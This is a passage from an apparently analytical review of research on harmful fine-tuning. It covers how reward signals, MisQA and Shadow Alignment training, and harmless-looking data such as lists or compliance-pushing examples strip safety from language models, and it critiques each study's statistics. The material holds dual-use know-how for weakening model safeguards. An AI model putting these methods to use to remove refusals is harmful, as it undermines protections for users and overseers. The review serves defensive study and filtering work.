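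Inoculation may also have worked differently in *Objective Matters*. In the original inoculation experiments, the answers contain the behaviour that the instruction requests. *Objective Matters* instead added requests for bad behaviour to half of its ordinary training prompts, and the answers to those prompts were presumably still correct. Such examples could teach a model to ignore requests to misbehave, which would make them more like refusals than inoculation.

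The effect of inoculation also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write wrong answers to the same trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set in the same way, with the same added instruction. When they tested it on unrelated questions with that instruction present, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. A related experiment found a similar benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. How familiar a dataset's answers are depends on the model being trained as well as the text, so researchers can't fully describe it without naming the model.

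### When a reward replaces the answers

SFT, DPO and ORPO all need example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a numerical score called a reward determines which of them become more likely. The reward, instead of example answers, can then determine whether the model becomes more or less harmful.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when this kind of training should leave safety unchanged. They consider training that maximises the reward but penalises movement away from the original model. For a given prompt, let $g$ be the expected reward of a way of answering, $s$ the probability that it is safe, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training multiplies the original probability of each way of answering by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.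 The change in safety then satisfies

$$|\Delta_{\text{safety}}| \le \frac{|\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the mean are those of the original model. If the reward has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and otherwise complies, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, the ideal result is a refusal rate of 88%. Swapping the rewards makes it 12%, and equal rewards leave it at 50%. The prompt and the training algorithm are the same in all three cases.

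In the experiments, models that learned mathematics or programming from rewards for correct answers stayed about as safe as before, while models that learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning became less safe. This fits the theory, but the two groups learned from different data, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the method.

Rewards can also make a model more harmful. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, reports that reinforcement learning on a single prompt, with no example answers, weakened the safety of 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

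A single example is the smallest possible dataset by count, but that doesn't mean a model needs almost no information to become harmful. The model already had the knowledge to answer harmful requests, and the reward steered it towards doing so. Developers often obtain rewards from a model trained on human preferences, as Google did for Gemma 2. Such a reward model can supply information that would otherwise come from a dataset of labelled answers. A fair comparison between reinforcement learning and SFT would therefore have to count the data behind the reward as well as the training prompts, and a provider that screened only the prompts would miss the main source of the change.

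## Does the dataset decide which kinds of harm appear?

The dataset probably influences which kinds of harm appear, but harmful fine-tuning also spreads easily to kinds of harm that the training data never mention. Zhang and colleagues argue that the dataset is the main influence. Their evidence is the models' category profiles, meaning each model's unsafety scores broken down by kind of harm. Two models with the same overall score can have very different profiles. For example, one may answer questions about malware and refuse those about hate speech, while the other does the reverse.

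### How the argument works

Before harmful fine-tuning, the four models had different profiles. Mistral was already weak on illegal activity, malware and fraud, while Gemma 2 scored close to zero in every category. Training on MisQA removed most of these differences. Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4 had almost the same profile after LoRA and similar profiles after ORPO. QLoRA and AdaLoRA also produced this profile when they reduced safety enough. In all these runs, the models became most unsafe on illegal activity, malware, physical harm and fraud, and stayed fairly safe on legal opinion and health consultation.

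Zhang and colleagues then conclude by elimination that the dataset explains the final profile. They reason that neither the models' original safeguards nor the fine-tuning methods can explain it, because both differed and the models still ended up alike. As a check, the researchers repeated the training with the Shadow Alignment dataset. The successful runs again resembled one another, but their shared profile differed from the one MisQA had produced. For example, MisQA tended to raise the score for financial advice and Shadow Alignment had little effect on it, although both datasets contain financial advice examples.

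The MisQA runs shared their training data, but the researchers also scored all of them on the same 1,900 questions with the same three judge models. Either the questions or the judges could produce a shared harm profile, so both must be ruled out before the profile can be attributed to the dataset by elimination.

The comparison also leaves out the runs that did little damage, such as those with IA3. Choosing runs with high scores makes their profiles look more alike, because models that give unsafe answers to nearly everything can't differ much. But profiles can still differ considerably at a score of 0.75. For example, a model could refuse all 484 hate speech questions, give unsafe answers to everything else and score 0.745. So the similarity between the profiles is a real finding that needs an explanation.

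When fine-tuning does less damage, the model's original weaknesses may matter more in determining which harms appear. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a model that screens text for harm, raised the share of attacks that got past it from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate for malware and hacking rose from 10% to 40%, while several categories that had started at zero, including expert advice, barely changed. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning erodes safety most easily where a model was already close to making mistakes. However, the percentages are consistent with groups of only 10 or 16 prompts, so the rise for malware may be from one failure to four.

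### A willing answer can be safe

A model can answer a question harmlessly, and this happens more often in some categories than in others. OpenAI's policy, which supplied the categories for both datasets, prohibited tailored legal, financial and medical advice that no qualified person had reviewed. Many ordinary questions therefore count as forbidden, including two from Yang and colleagues' collection about how to evict a tenant legally and how to treat chronic pain. A sensible answer to either may break the policy, but a judge model could reasonably label it safe.

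For a category $k$, let $c_k$ be the share of questions that a model answers instead of refusing, and let $h_k$ be the share of those answers that the judges label unsafe. If the judges never label a refusal unsafe, the category's unsafety score is

$$s_k = c_k h_k.$$

If harmful fine-tuning makes a model answer everything, $c_k$ is 1 in every category and the profile is $h_k$. For example, if the judges labelled 95% of its answers about malware unsafe but only 30% of its answers about legal matters (invented figures), the model would score 0.95 and 0.30 in those categories. Any other model that answered everything in a similar way would have the same profile, whatever dataset or method produced it.

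This could explain why the profiles converge after training on MisQA. The most damaging methods brought Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4 to similar overall scores, mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. That looks like a ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as approaching an upper bound. If the ceiling exists because some willing answers are harmless, we would expect to find those answers in legal opinion and health consultation, the two categories where scores stayed low.

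Majority voting among the judges could also lower the number of unsafe answers detected in some categories. Zhang and colleagues chose the three judges because their safety policies collectively cover all ten categories, but an individual policy may not cover all of them. Suppose each judge catches 80% of the unsafe answers in any category its policy covers, and the judges make their errors independently. If all three policies cover a category, a majority vote would catch about 90% of the unsafe answers in it. If one policy doesn't cover the category and that judge never votes "unsafe", the other two would both have to do so, and the vote would catch only 64%.

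A model's harmfulness score can depend heavily on the test. Russinovich and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a single prompt and scored the resulting model on several benchmarks. Its attack success rate was 94% on AdvBench and 46% on StrongREJECT. The two benchmarks have different questions and scoring methods, so a gap this large between two categories of harm may come from the tests rather than the training.

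There is also some evidence that models trained on different data can be vulnerable to the same categories of harm. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) examined a Llama model and a Qwen model after training on reasoning and on medical assistance. It suggests that models may be especially vulnerable in certain categories regardless of the model or training task, though the Qwen model's pattern was slightly different. If so, the models or the test questions partly determine which kinds of harm appear.

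Measuring $c_k$ and $h_k$ separately would help settle the matter. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) does this with one classifier for harmful content and another for compliance. Zhang and colleagues could apply a compliance classifier to the answers they already have. If the models answered nearly all the legal questions, the low score in that category would come from harmless answers. If the models still refused many, training would have left some of the original safeguards in place.

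### The financial advice contrast

The comparison between datasets is the most important step in the argument because it is the only one that changes the training data while keeping the test and the judges fixed. The financial advice example is based on just 56 test questions.

For one model with a score near 0.5, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{56}} \approx 0.13.$$

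The margin of error for the difference between two models is about 0.19, or 11 of the 56 questions, if their errors are independent. The actual margin is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions and their errors will tend to be correlated. Zhang and colleagues publish the category scores only as charts and don't report a margin of error for the difference.

The contrast reportedly holds for the effectively fine-tuned models in general, so it is less likely to be a chance result from a single training run. But every model answers the same 56 questions. If a few of those happen to suit the style of MisQA's answers, the same error will appear in every run.

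The researchers also had ten categories to choose an example from. Even if the datasets had identical effects and the categories were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten differences exceeded its 95% margin. The contrast would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted it, or if it recurred on new questions. About 190 financial questions would reduce the margin on a difference to 0.10, and about 770 to 0.05.

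If the contrast is real, it could have several causes. One is the number of examples about financial advice, which is 30 in MisQA and 10 in Shadow Alignment. However, these examples make up a slightly larger share of Shadow Alignment (10%) than of MisQA (7.7%).

A second possibility is that Shadow Alignment did less damage overall. Suppose a model answers 90% of malware questions and 30% of financial ones after a little harmful training, and 95% of both after more training on the same kind of data. The two profiles would be very different even though the kind of data had not changed. ORPO averaged 0.61 with Shadow Alignment and 0.75 with MisQA, so the Shadow Alignment models may not have reached the point at which profiles converge. A fair comparison would first match the models on overall score, for instance by stopping the MisQA training early.

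The explanation most favourable to Zhang and colleagues is that the two datasets' answers differ in content. The jailbreak prompts used to produce MisQA's answers may have led ChatGPT to give reckless financial advice or leave out the usual warnings, while Shadow Alignment's financial answers may have been blander. Training on the reckless answers would raise $h_k$ even if the models had always been willing to discuss investments. This would be a real effect of the dataset, but nobody has compared the two sets of financial answers to check.

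### Are categories with similar answers more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation for why MisQA makes a model more harmful in some categories than in others. They suggest that a model can quickly pick up the common pattern when a category's training answers are similar, but has more trouble generalising when the answers are varied, so the category stays safer.

To test this, the researchers used a small model from the Qwen3 family that converts a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They then averaged this similarity over the answers within each category. The table shows the averages for the ten tested categories, next to what they report about harm after training on MisQA.

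| Category | Similarity of training answers | Harm after MisQA |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.795 | High |
| Hate speech | 0.736 | Not singled out |
| Privacy violations | 0.725 | Not singled out |
| Fraud | 0.702 | High |
| Pornography | 0.685 | Not singled out |
| Financial advice | 0.681 | Not singled out |
| Physical harm | 0.670 | High |
| Illegal activity | 0.660 | High |
| Health consultation | 0.651 | Low |
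| Legal opinion | 0.636 | Low |

Malware and legal opinion, at the two ends of the table, fit the theory well, but the categories in the middle don't. Illegal activity and health consultation differ by only 0.008 in similarity, yet illegal activity ended high in harm and health consultation ended low. Illegal activity and malware differ by 0.135, and both ended high. Hate speech and privacy violations have more similar answers than three of the four high-harm categories, but the researchers don't list either among the most vulnerable.

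The four high-harm categories have an average similarity of 0.706, and the four middle categories, which the researchers didn't single out, average 0.707. Similarity therefore doesn't distinguish these two groups. Any overall correlation depends on legal opinion and health consultation, whose harm scores may be low because many answers to such questions are harmless even when the model doesn't refuse.

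Zhang and colleagues report a positive correlation but no coefficient. Treating the last column as three ranks, with the unnamed categories in the middle, gives a rank correlation of about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with only ten categories. Without the two advice categories, the correlation falls to about −0.2. The exact category scores might give a different answer, since three ranks lose a lot of detail.

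Economic harm has the lowest similarity of the 13 categories, at 0.627, and the researchers also cite it as an example of varied answers slowing the damage. But the test set has no questions on economic harm, so their experiment can't show how vulnerable that category is.

A rough calculation suggests that the mechanism, even if it works, may be weak. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. If $n$ pushes are equally strong and the average cosine between any two of them is $\rho$, then the strength of their average, relative to a single push, is

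$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

Each MisQA category has 30 examples. If we generously assume that the pushes from two answers are as similar as the answers themselves, the combined push would be about 11% stronger for malware than for legal opinion, but less than 1% stronger for illegal activity than for health consultation. Small differences can build up over many updates, but the difference between illegal activity and health consultation is very small.

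The theory also concerns how fast a model learns, whereas the profiles describe the model after training. LoRA's overall score had already levelled off at five examples per category, so slower categories had time to catch up by 30. They may not have, but the overall score would hardly show the difference. Legal opinion supplies 67 of the 1,900 questions, so a rise of 0.2 there would add only 0.007 to the overall score. The researchers could check by plotting a separate curve for each category from their runs on datasets of different sizes. If the theory is right, malware should level off well before legal opinion.

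The similarity analysis didn't cover Shadow Alignment, where it could have tested the main claim. If similarity explains why the two datasets produced different profiles, the financial answers in Shadow Alignment should be less alike than those in MisQA, which could be checked without further training.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests looking instead at how far the data push a model from refusing to complying, so a dataset can pass a check for harmful content and still weaken safety. Training on an answer to a malware request greatly changes a model that would have refused it, while training on an answer to an ordinary legal question changes almost nothing. The size of this change distinguishes illegal activity from health consultation much better than similarity does. It doesn't fully explain which kinds of harm appear, though, because a change learnt from malware examples could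 also affect how the model treats other topics.

### Harm in categories the model never trained on

If each category depended mainly on its own training examples, a category without any should stay fairly safe. Several experiments have found the opposite.

Yang and colleagues trained models without examples of illegal activity, hate speech or malware, but the models still violated policy on 98% to 99.5% of questions about those topics. Two people rated a Llama 2 model's answers to these questions and put 76% in the most harmful of five grades and another 18% in the grade below. Training only on English examples also raised the model's violation rate from 19.5% to 98.5% on questions in Chinese, and from 19.0% to 92.5% on questions in French.

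Their experiment on the number of training categories suggests the same thing. Training on more categories seems to make the model slightly more harmful, since the harmfulness score rose at each step from two categories to ten, but two were enough to reach 90% of the score for ten. The researchers don't give the untrained model's score in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the *increase* two categories produced. The scores are also surprisingly low for such harmful models, at about 0.015. They may come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which the researchers used elsewhere. Its main categories are hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it could easily miss an answer about malware.

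Later work found similar transfer in newer models. Russinovich and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on one fairly mild prompt about misinformation. The model's attack success rate on a benchmark with 44 categories of harm rose from 13% to 93%, and the researchers saw similar patterns in their other models. Their employer, Microsoft (2026), reports in a blog post that vulnerability increased across all the benchmark's categories. Transfer between categories is therefore not limited to supervised fine-tuning.

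Harmful data from outside a category may weaken a model's refusals in that category more than data from within it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained a Qwen programming model on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, using LoRA with the same settings. Two of the datasets contained harmful programming requests and the third contained general ones. All three weakened the model's refusals on three tests of harmful programming, and the general dataset weakened them most on every test, with attack success rates between 91.6% and 98.5%.

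That experiment used only one model, and the general dataset may have included some programming-related requests. The result is still evidence against the idea that a dataset's topics determine which kinds of harm follow. The choice of dataset can affect how much harm appears, since the three datasets had different effects even though they were the same size, but their topics weren't a good guide to which would be worst.

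Fine-tuning on one kind of harm may spread to others because it changes what a model does after recognising a harmful request. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models to detect harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with 96% to 99% of harmful requests in one test. Yet in the later layers, the classifiers still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of a model, so the original safety mechanism may have changed, but the models still contained the information needed to recognise harm. If a model handles all harmful requests through the same step between recognition and refusal, weakening that step with examples of fraud would also weaken it for malware.

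Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. They identified weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Setting at most about 0.001% of the model's weights to zero, or around 80,000 in a model with eight billion, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks.

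They also selected the weights using a single kind of harm, excluding examples that overlapped with the kind they tested. Weights selected from malware examples also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while a set for answering trivia questions had almost no overlap with the harmful ones. The pruned models also refused more *harmless* questions about financial advice, which suggests that the topic is close to the boundary of what models refuse. A small change in training could therefore raise or lower the financial advice score.

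Orgad and colleagues caution that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but are not the whole mechanism. Categories of harm can share a large part of the mechanism and still differ in other ways, so their result is compatible with a model being more harmful in some categories than in others.

Easy transfer and uneven profiles are also compatible because the experiments measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model stopped refusing, which is close to $c_k$, while Zhang and colleagues measured the number of unsafe answers, which also depends on $h_k$. Harmful fine-tuning could make a model willing to answer nearly everything while its answers to legal questions remained mostly harmless. Yang and colleagues' three untrained categories can't be used to test this, because an answer about malware or hate speech is usually harmful.

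Leaving one category at a time out of MisQA would show how much each category's own examples matter. A researcher could replace the 30 financial advice examples with examples from the other categories, which would keep the dataset the same size, and train the model again. If the financial advice score fell much further than the other scores, the removed examples would be responsible for it. If the financial advice score hardly changed, it would depend on the dataset as a whole or on the test.

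### Repairing models with two safety datasets

Zhang and colleagues also compared two datasets for realignment, the further training meant to restore safety. Both came from public collections of paired answers, one preferable to the other. They used Llama Guard 3 to sort examples from the first collection, hh-rlhf, into ten categories and took 50 from each, for a total of 500. The second, safe-rlhf, was already labeled with 19 categories, and they took 50 examples from each, for a total of 950. They had damaged versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with each of the six methods, and they then tried all six methods to repair them with these datasets.

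The repaired models had similar category profiles within each dataset, even though the damaged models they started from varied a lot. The profiles differed between the two datasets. The researchers conclude that a repaired model's category profile depends mainly on the dataset, and that the base model and the method may have little influence on it.

This evidence is in one way stronger than the evidence from harmful training. Many repaired models had intermediate scores rather than the highest scores the questions and judges allowed, so their similarity is harder to explain by the models simply answering every question.

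The two datasets also restored safety to different degrees. After LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA had damaged Llama 3.1's safety, repair on hh-rlhf with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or IA3 lowered its unsafety score by at most 0.20. Repair with safe-rlhf generally worked better. In repeated rounds of damage and repair with ORPO, hh-rlhf helped only in the first round, and the unsafety score then stayed at about 0.77.

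Zhang and colleagues attribute safe-rlhf's advantage to its greater size and wider range of categories. Both datasets have 50 examples per category, so safe-rlhf is larger only because it has more categories, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of range. Training on 500 safe-rlhf examples spread over all 19 categories would separate them. The preferred answers could also differ in quality, since one dataset may contain clearer refusals.

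Some repairs may have made models worse, because the preferred answers in these collections only have to be more benign than the alternatives. Gemma 2 was still very safe after most of the harmful training, and repairing it with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO raised its unsafety score. Some versions of Llama 3.1 that IA3 or DPO had barely damaged also became less safe after repair. Imitating the preferred answers seems to move a model towards the level of caution in the data, which makes a badly damaged model safer but a cautious one less safe. That would be an effect of the dataset, and it would help to explain why the repaired models ended up alike.

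The labels could be used to test the influence of categories more precisely. The hh-rlhf sample has a category for specialised advice, which safe-rlhf lacks, while safe-rlhf has one for cybercrime, which hh-rlhf doesn't list separately. If a category's own examples matter most, hh-rlhf should do relatively well on legal, financial and health questions, and safe-rlhf on malware. The researchers describe the two sets of profiles as different but don't report whether they differ in this way.

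Narrow safety training also seems to transfer to other kinds of harm. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) compared broad safety training with training focused on harassment or on illegal activity, using four ethical outlooks. On 18 general harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 95.6% of the time. Broad training reduced this to an average of 3% (range 1.1% to 8.9%), and narrow training to an average of 9% (range 2.2% to 20.0%). Broad coverage helped somewhat, but most of the reduction evidently didn't require it, although some of the requests may have been close to the training topics.

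The profiles could differ partly because some repairs worked better than others, just as profiles after harmful training could differ partly because some models were damaged more. A model that has regained most of its refusals will have a different profile from one that has regained only a few. Zhang and colleagues have 36 combinations of damage and repair for each model and dataset, so they could compare a run on hh-rlhf with a run on safe-rlhf that ended at the same overall score. They would also need to check that both models still gave coherent answers. Repairing Llama 3.1 with LoRA on hh-rlhf lowered its utility score from 77.5 to 55.8, and a model that has lost that much ability may seem safe in some categories only because it can no longer answer the questions.

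## Which properties of the data do the damage?

Openly harmful content does damage, but a dataset without any can still weaken a model's refusals. The examples that do this tend to be willing, open-ended answers, which push the model towards complying with any request. Emergent misalignment, the broader misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow flawed data, seems to depend more on whether the answers work against the person asking. Several methods can rank examples by risk before training, often correctly, but the rankings don't predict how much damage a particular fine-tuning method will do.

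### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether a few examples cause most of the damage that ordinary data can do. They removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with answers, then searched for the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones inside a Llama 2 chat model.

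One of their measures compares the model's internal state at the end of each answer. The other compares gradients. The gradient $g(z)$ of an example $z$ shows how the loss on that example changes as the weights change. After one training step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by about

$$\eta\, g(z)\cdot g(z').$$

If a harmless example's gradient points the same way as a harmful one's, training on the harmless example also makes the harmful answer a little more likely. The researchers averaged the gradients of ten harmful examples to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, and those of the same ten requests with safe answers to get $g_{\text{safe}}$. After scaling the gradients to remove a bias towards short answers, they scored each harmless example by

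$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually commits itself to answering or refusing.

The subtraction was essential. Without it, the 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples led to an attack success rate of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-scoring ones to 47.9%, the reverse of what the score should predict. With it, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%. Harmful answers and refusals presumably have much in common, such as ordinary English prose, and the subtraction removes it.

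The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. An attack counted as successful if GPT-3.5 rated the answer at the most harmful of five levels.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 closest by internal state | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 closest by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The best selections from Alpaca did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8%. They did about twice as much damage as the whole of Alpaca, which suggests that the rest of the dataset dilutes their effect. This second comparison is loose because the model made one pass over the whole dataset and five over the selections. Results for the gradient method on Dolly had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, so comparisons of datasets based on one run each may be unreliable.

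The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Even randomly chosen mathematics problems did more damage than randomly chosen examples from general datasets. One possible reason is that step-by-step solutions and numbered lists have the same layout as detailed instructions for something harmful, though He and colleagues didn't test this by rewriting the same answers in another format.

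The ten harmful examples all concerned illegal activities, but the selections weakened refusals on a test with many kinds of harmful request. This fits the evidence that damage spreads easily from one category of harmful request to others.

### Features of whole datasets

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, compared datasets rather than single examples. They trained Llama 3.1 with LoRA on Alpaca, on two openly harmful datasets, and on one dataset each from engineering, law and cybersecurity. They stopped every run at the same training loss to keep the amount of learning comparable, then attacked each model with three automated jailbreaks.

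The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% after fine-tuning on the four ordinary datasets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after fine-tuning on the two harmful ones. The rates for individual attacks are all multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test set of 80 requests. If so, fine-tuning on the ordinary datasets added about one or two harmful answers per attack. Nearly all the variation comes from whether the dataset was harmful.

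The researchers then measured 13 features of the datasets and correlated each with attack success. Six were statistically significant:

| Feature | Rank correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.70 |
| Variety of words in prompts | 0.61 |
| Positive sentiment of prompts | −0.66 |
| Variety of words in answers | −0.71 |

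Variety of words is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so the first and last rows may reflect the same thing.

The significance of these correlations is doubtful. The published p-value for a correlation of 0.71 is 0.0009, which is what 18 independent data points would give, presumably six datasets times three attacks. But each feature has only six values, one per dataset, so the results of three attacks on the same model aren't independent data points. With six points, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11.

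To test for causation, Pandey and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides a feature's effect into an indirect part that passes through some intermediate change and a direct part that doesn't. The intermediate change was drift, which is how much the model's internal representations moved between training checkpoints. Toxic prompts had an estimated total effect of 0.88, mostly through drift (0.82), while toxic answers had an estimated total effect of 0.94, mostly direct (0.84).

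These estimates are causal only if nothing else about the datasets influences both drift and attack success. That is hard to believe because the most toxic datasets also teach the model to answer harmful questions. The researchers highlight the direct effect of toxic answers, but its p-value of 0.59 is far from significant. It would be more convincing to change one feature of a dataset, for instance by shortening every answer, and train a model on each version.

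### Similarity to other data

Zhang and colleagues suggested that similar answers within a category of MisQA speed up the damage. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that similarity also matters in harmless data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by a model's internal representations and trained on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-style questions. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 56.3% of test questions, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method selects. On Dolly, the figures were 68.7% for a cluster of similar examples and 52.3% for the examples selected by He and colleagues' method.

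Lists may be harmful in themselves or only because they resemble one another. The Alpaca result can't show which, because the chosen cluster was both uniform and made of lists. A uniform cluster of some other kind, such as short factual answers, would be a better test.

In their main experiment, the researchers varied the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the examples that first taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers rarely publish those examples, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They took pre-trained Llama 2 models and trained them on ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful requests with responses from the official Llama 2 chat model. For each later fine-tuning task, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task's data, the same number of the least similar examples, and a random set.

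The four tasks were the list-style questions, 100 openly harmful examples, a large sample of Alpaca, and SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after training on the tasks, and the last two columns show simple averages over the four.

| Model | Safety examples | Before, most similar | Before, least similar | After, most similar | After, least similar |
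|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 16.7 | 10.3 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 30.0 | 24.7 | 77.4 | 69.0 |

Low similarity gave a safer model on average in every row. The paper's headline figure is a reduction in harmfulness of up to 10.33 percentage points, with the larger model, 5,000 safety examples and SAMSum. However, its results include a larger reduction of 11.66 points, for the openly harmful examples with 1,000 safety examples. In one case, low similarity left the smaller model 2.67 points more harmful.

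The average effect of similarity is 2.6 points on the smaller model and 6.9 on the larger, much smaller than the headline figure. The larger model was also already 5 or 6 points safer before fine-tuning when its safety examples were dissimilar, so most of its later advantage may not have come from the fine-tuning. Using 5,000 safety examples instead of 1,000 lowered the smaller model's harmfulness after fine-tuning by 7 or 8 points, considerably more than similarity did.

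Even a modest effect of similarity would matter for assigning blame, because similarity depends on the model's earlier training as well as the new dataset. The same hundred examples could be riskier for one model than for another, depending on how each developer taught its model to refuse.

### Scoring examples by compliance

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from a simple account of why harmless data weaken safety. (They are not the group behind MisQA.) They found that a model trained on harmless data could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more compliant. Tian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about openly harmful training. *DataShield* therefore scores each example by how far it would push the model towards complying:

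1. **Find the direction of compliance.** The method takes 100 harmful requests, each with a full answer and a refusal, and records the model's internal activations while it processes each response. The average for full answers minus the average for refusals gives a direction $v$.
2. **Choose a layer.** In each layer of the network, the method measures how cleanly $v$ separates full answers from refusals, compared with how much the answers of each kind vary among themselves. It keeps the layer with the cleanest separation.
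3. **Score every training example.** The score compares the answer in the dataset with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y_{\text{data}}) - h(y_{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v.$$

Here $h$ is the average activation over an answer's tokens. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt is slow, so the method estimates $h(y_{\text{own}})$ from the activation at the end of the prompt.

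The risk of a training example depends on the model as well as the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dataset's answer has a value of 5 along $v$ and the model's own answer has a value of 2. The score is 3, and training would push the model towards compliance. If the model's own answer were also at 5, the score would be 0, however compliant the dataset's answer looked.

The researchers trained three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The table gives attack success rates (%) on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

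| Model and dataset | Before training | 1,000 random | 1,000 highest | 1,000 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 10.2 |

The method and size stay the same across each row, so the large differences must come from the choice of examples or from chance. On Llama 3, two equal-sized selections from Dolly, a harmless dataset, led to rates of 91% and 2%.

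In Dolly, the high-scoring examples were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions, and their answers were much longer. The low-scoring ones were mostly classification, extracting facts from a passage, and questions about a supplied text. Answer length could also explain the very low rates in the last column, because a model trained to reply in a few words might comply with a harmful request and still say too little for a judge to call the reply harmful.

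Removing examples is a harder test and a more practical one, because a developer usually wants to keep most of the data. The researchers took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest.

| Model and dataset | Before training | All 10,000 | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
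| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 47.0 |

Filtering out 2,000 examples prevented between 29% and 86% of the rise in attack success, but Llama 3 still complied with 60% of the requests after training on the filtered Dolly data. The damage evidently isn't confined to a few bad examples that a filter can remove. Removing examples also shortens training, and a comparison with 2,000 random removals would show how much of the benefit comes from shorter training.

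The paper also reports gains for Qwen2.5, but its figures for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly are identical on all three tests to its figures for Llama 3 with a rival filter. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

### Scoring examples by their push on the weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured a similar push in the weights rather than in the activations. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result to get a "danger" direction. They got a "safety" direction in the same way, by training the original model with DPO on safety data.

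During training on Alpaca and Dolly, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Safety declined at a different rate from this drift. In one run with Qwen3, most of the drift happened early, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. It seems the weights can move some distance in the danger direction before the model stops refusing harmful requests.

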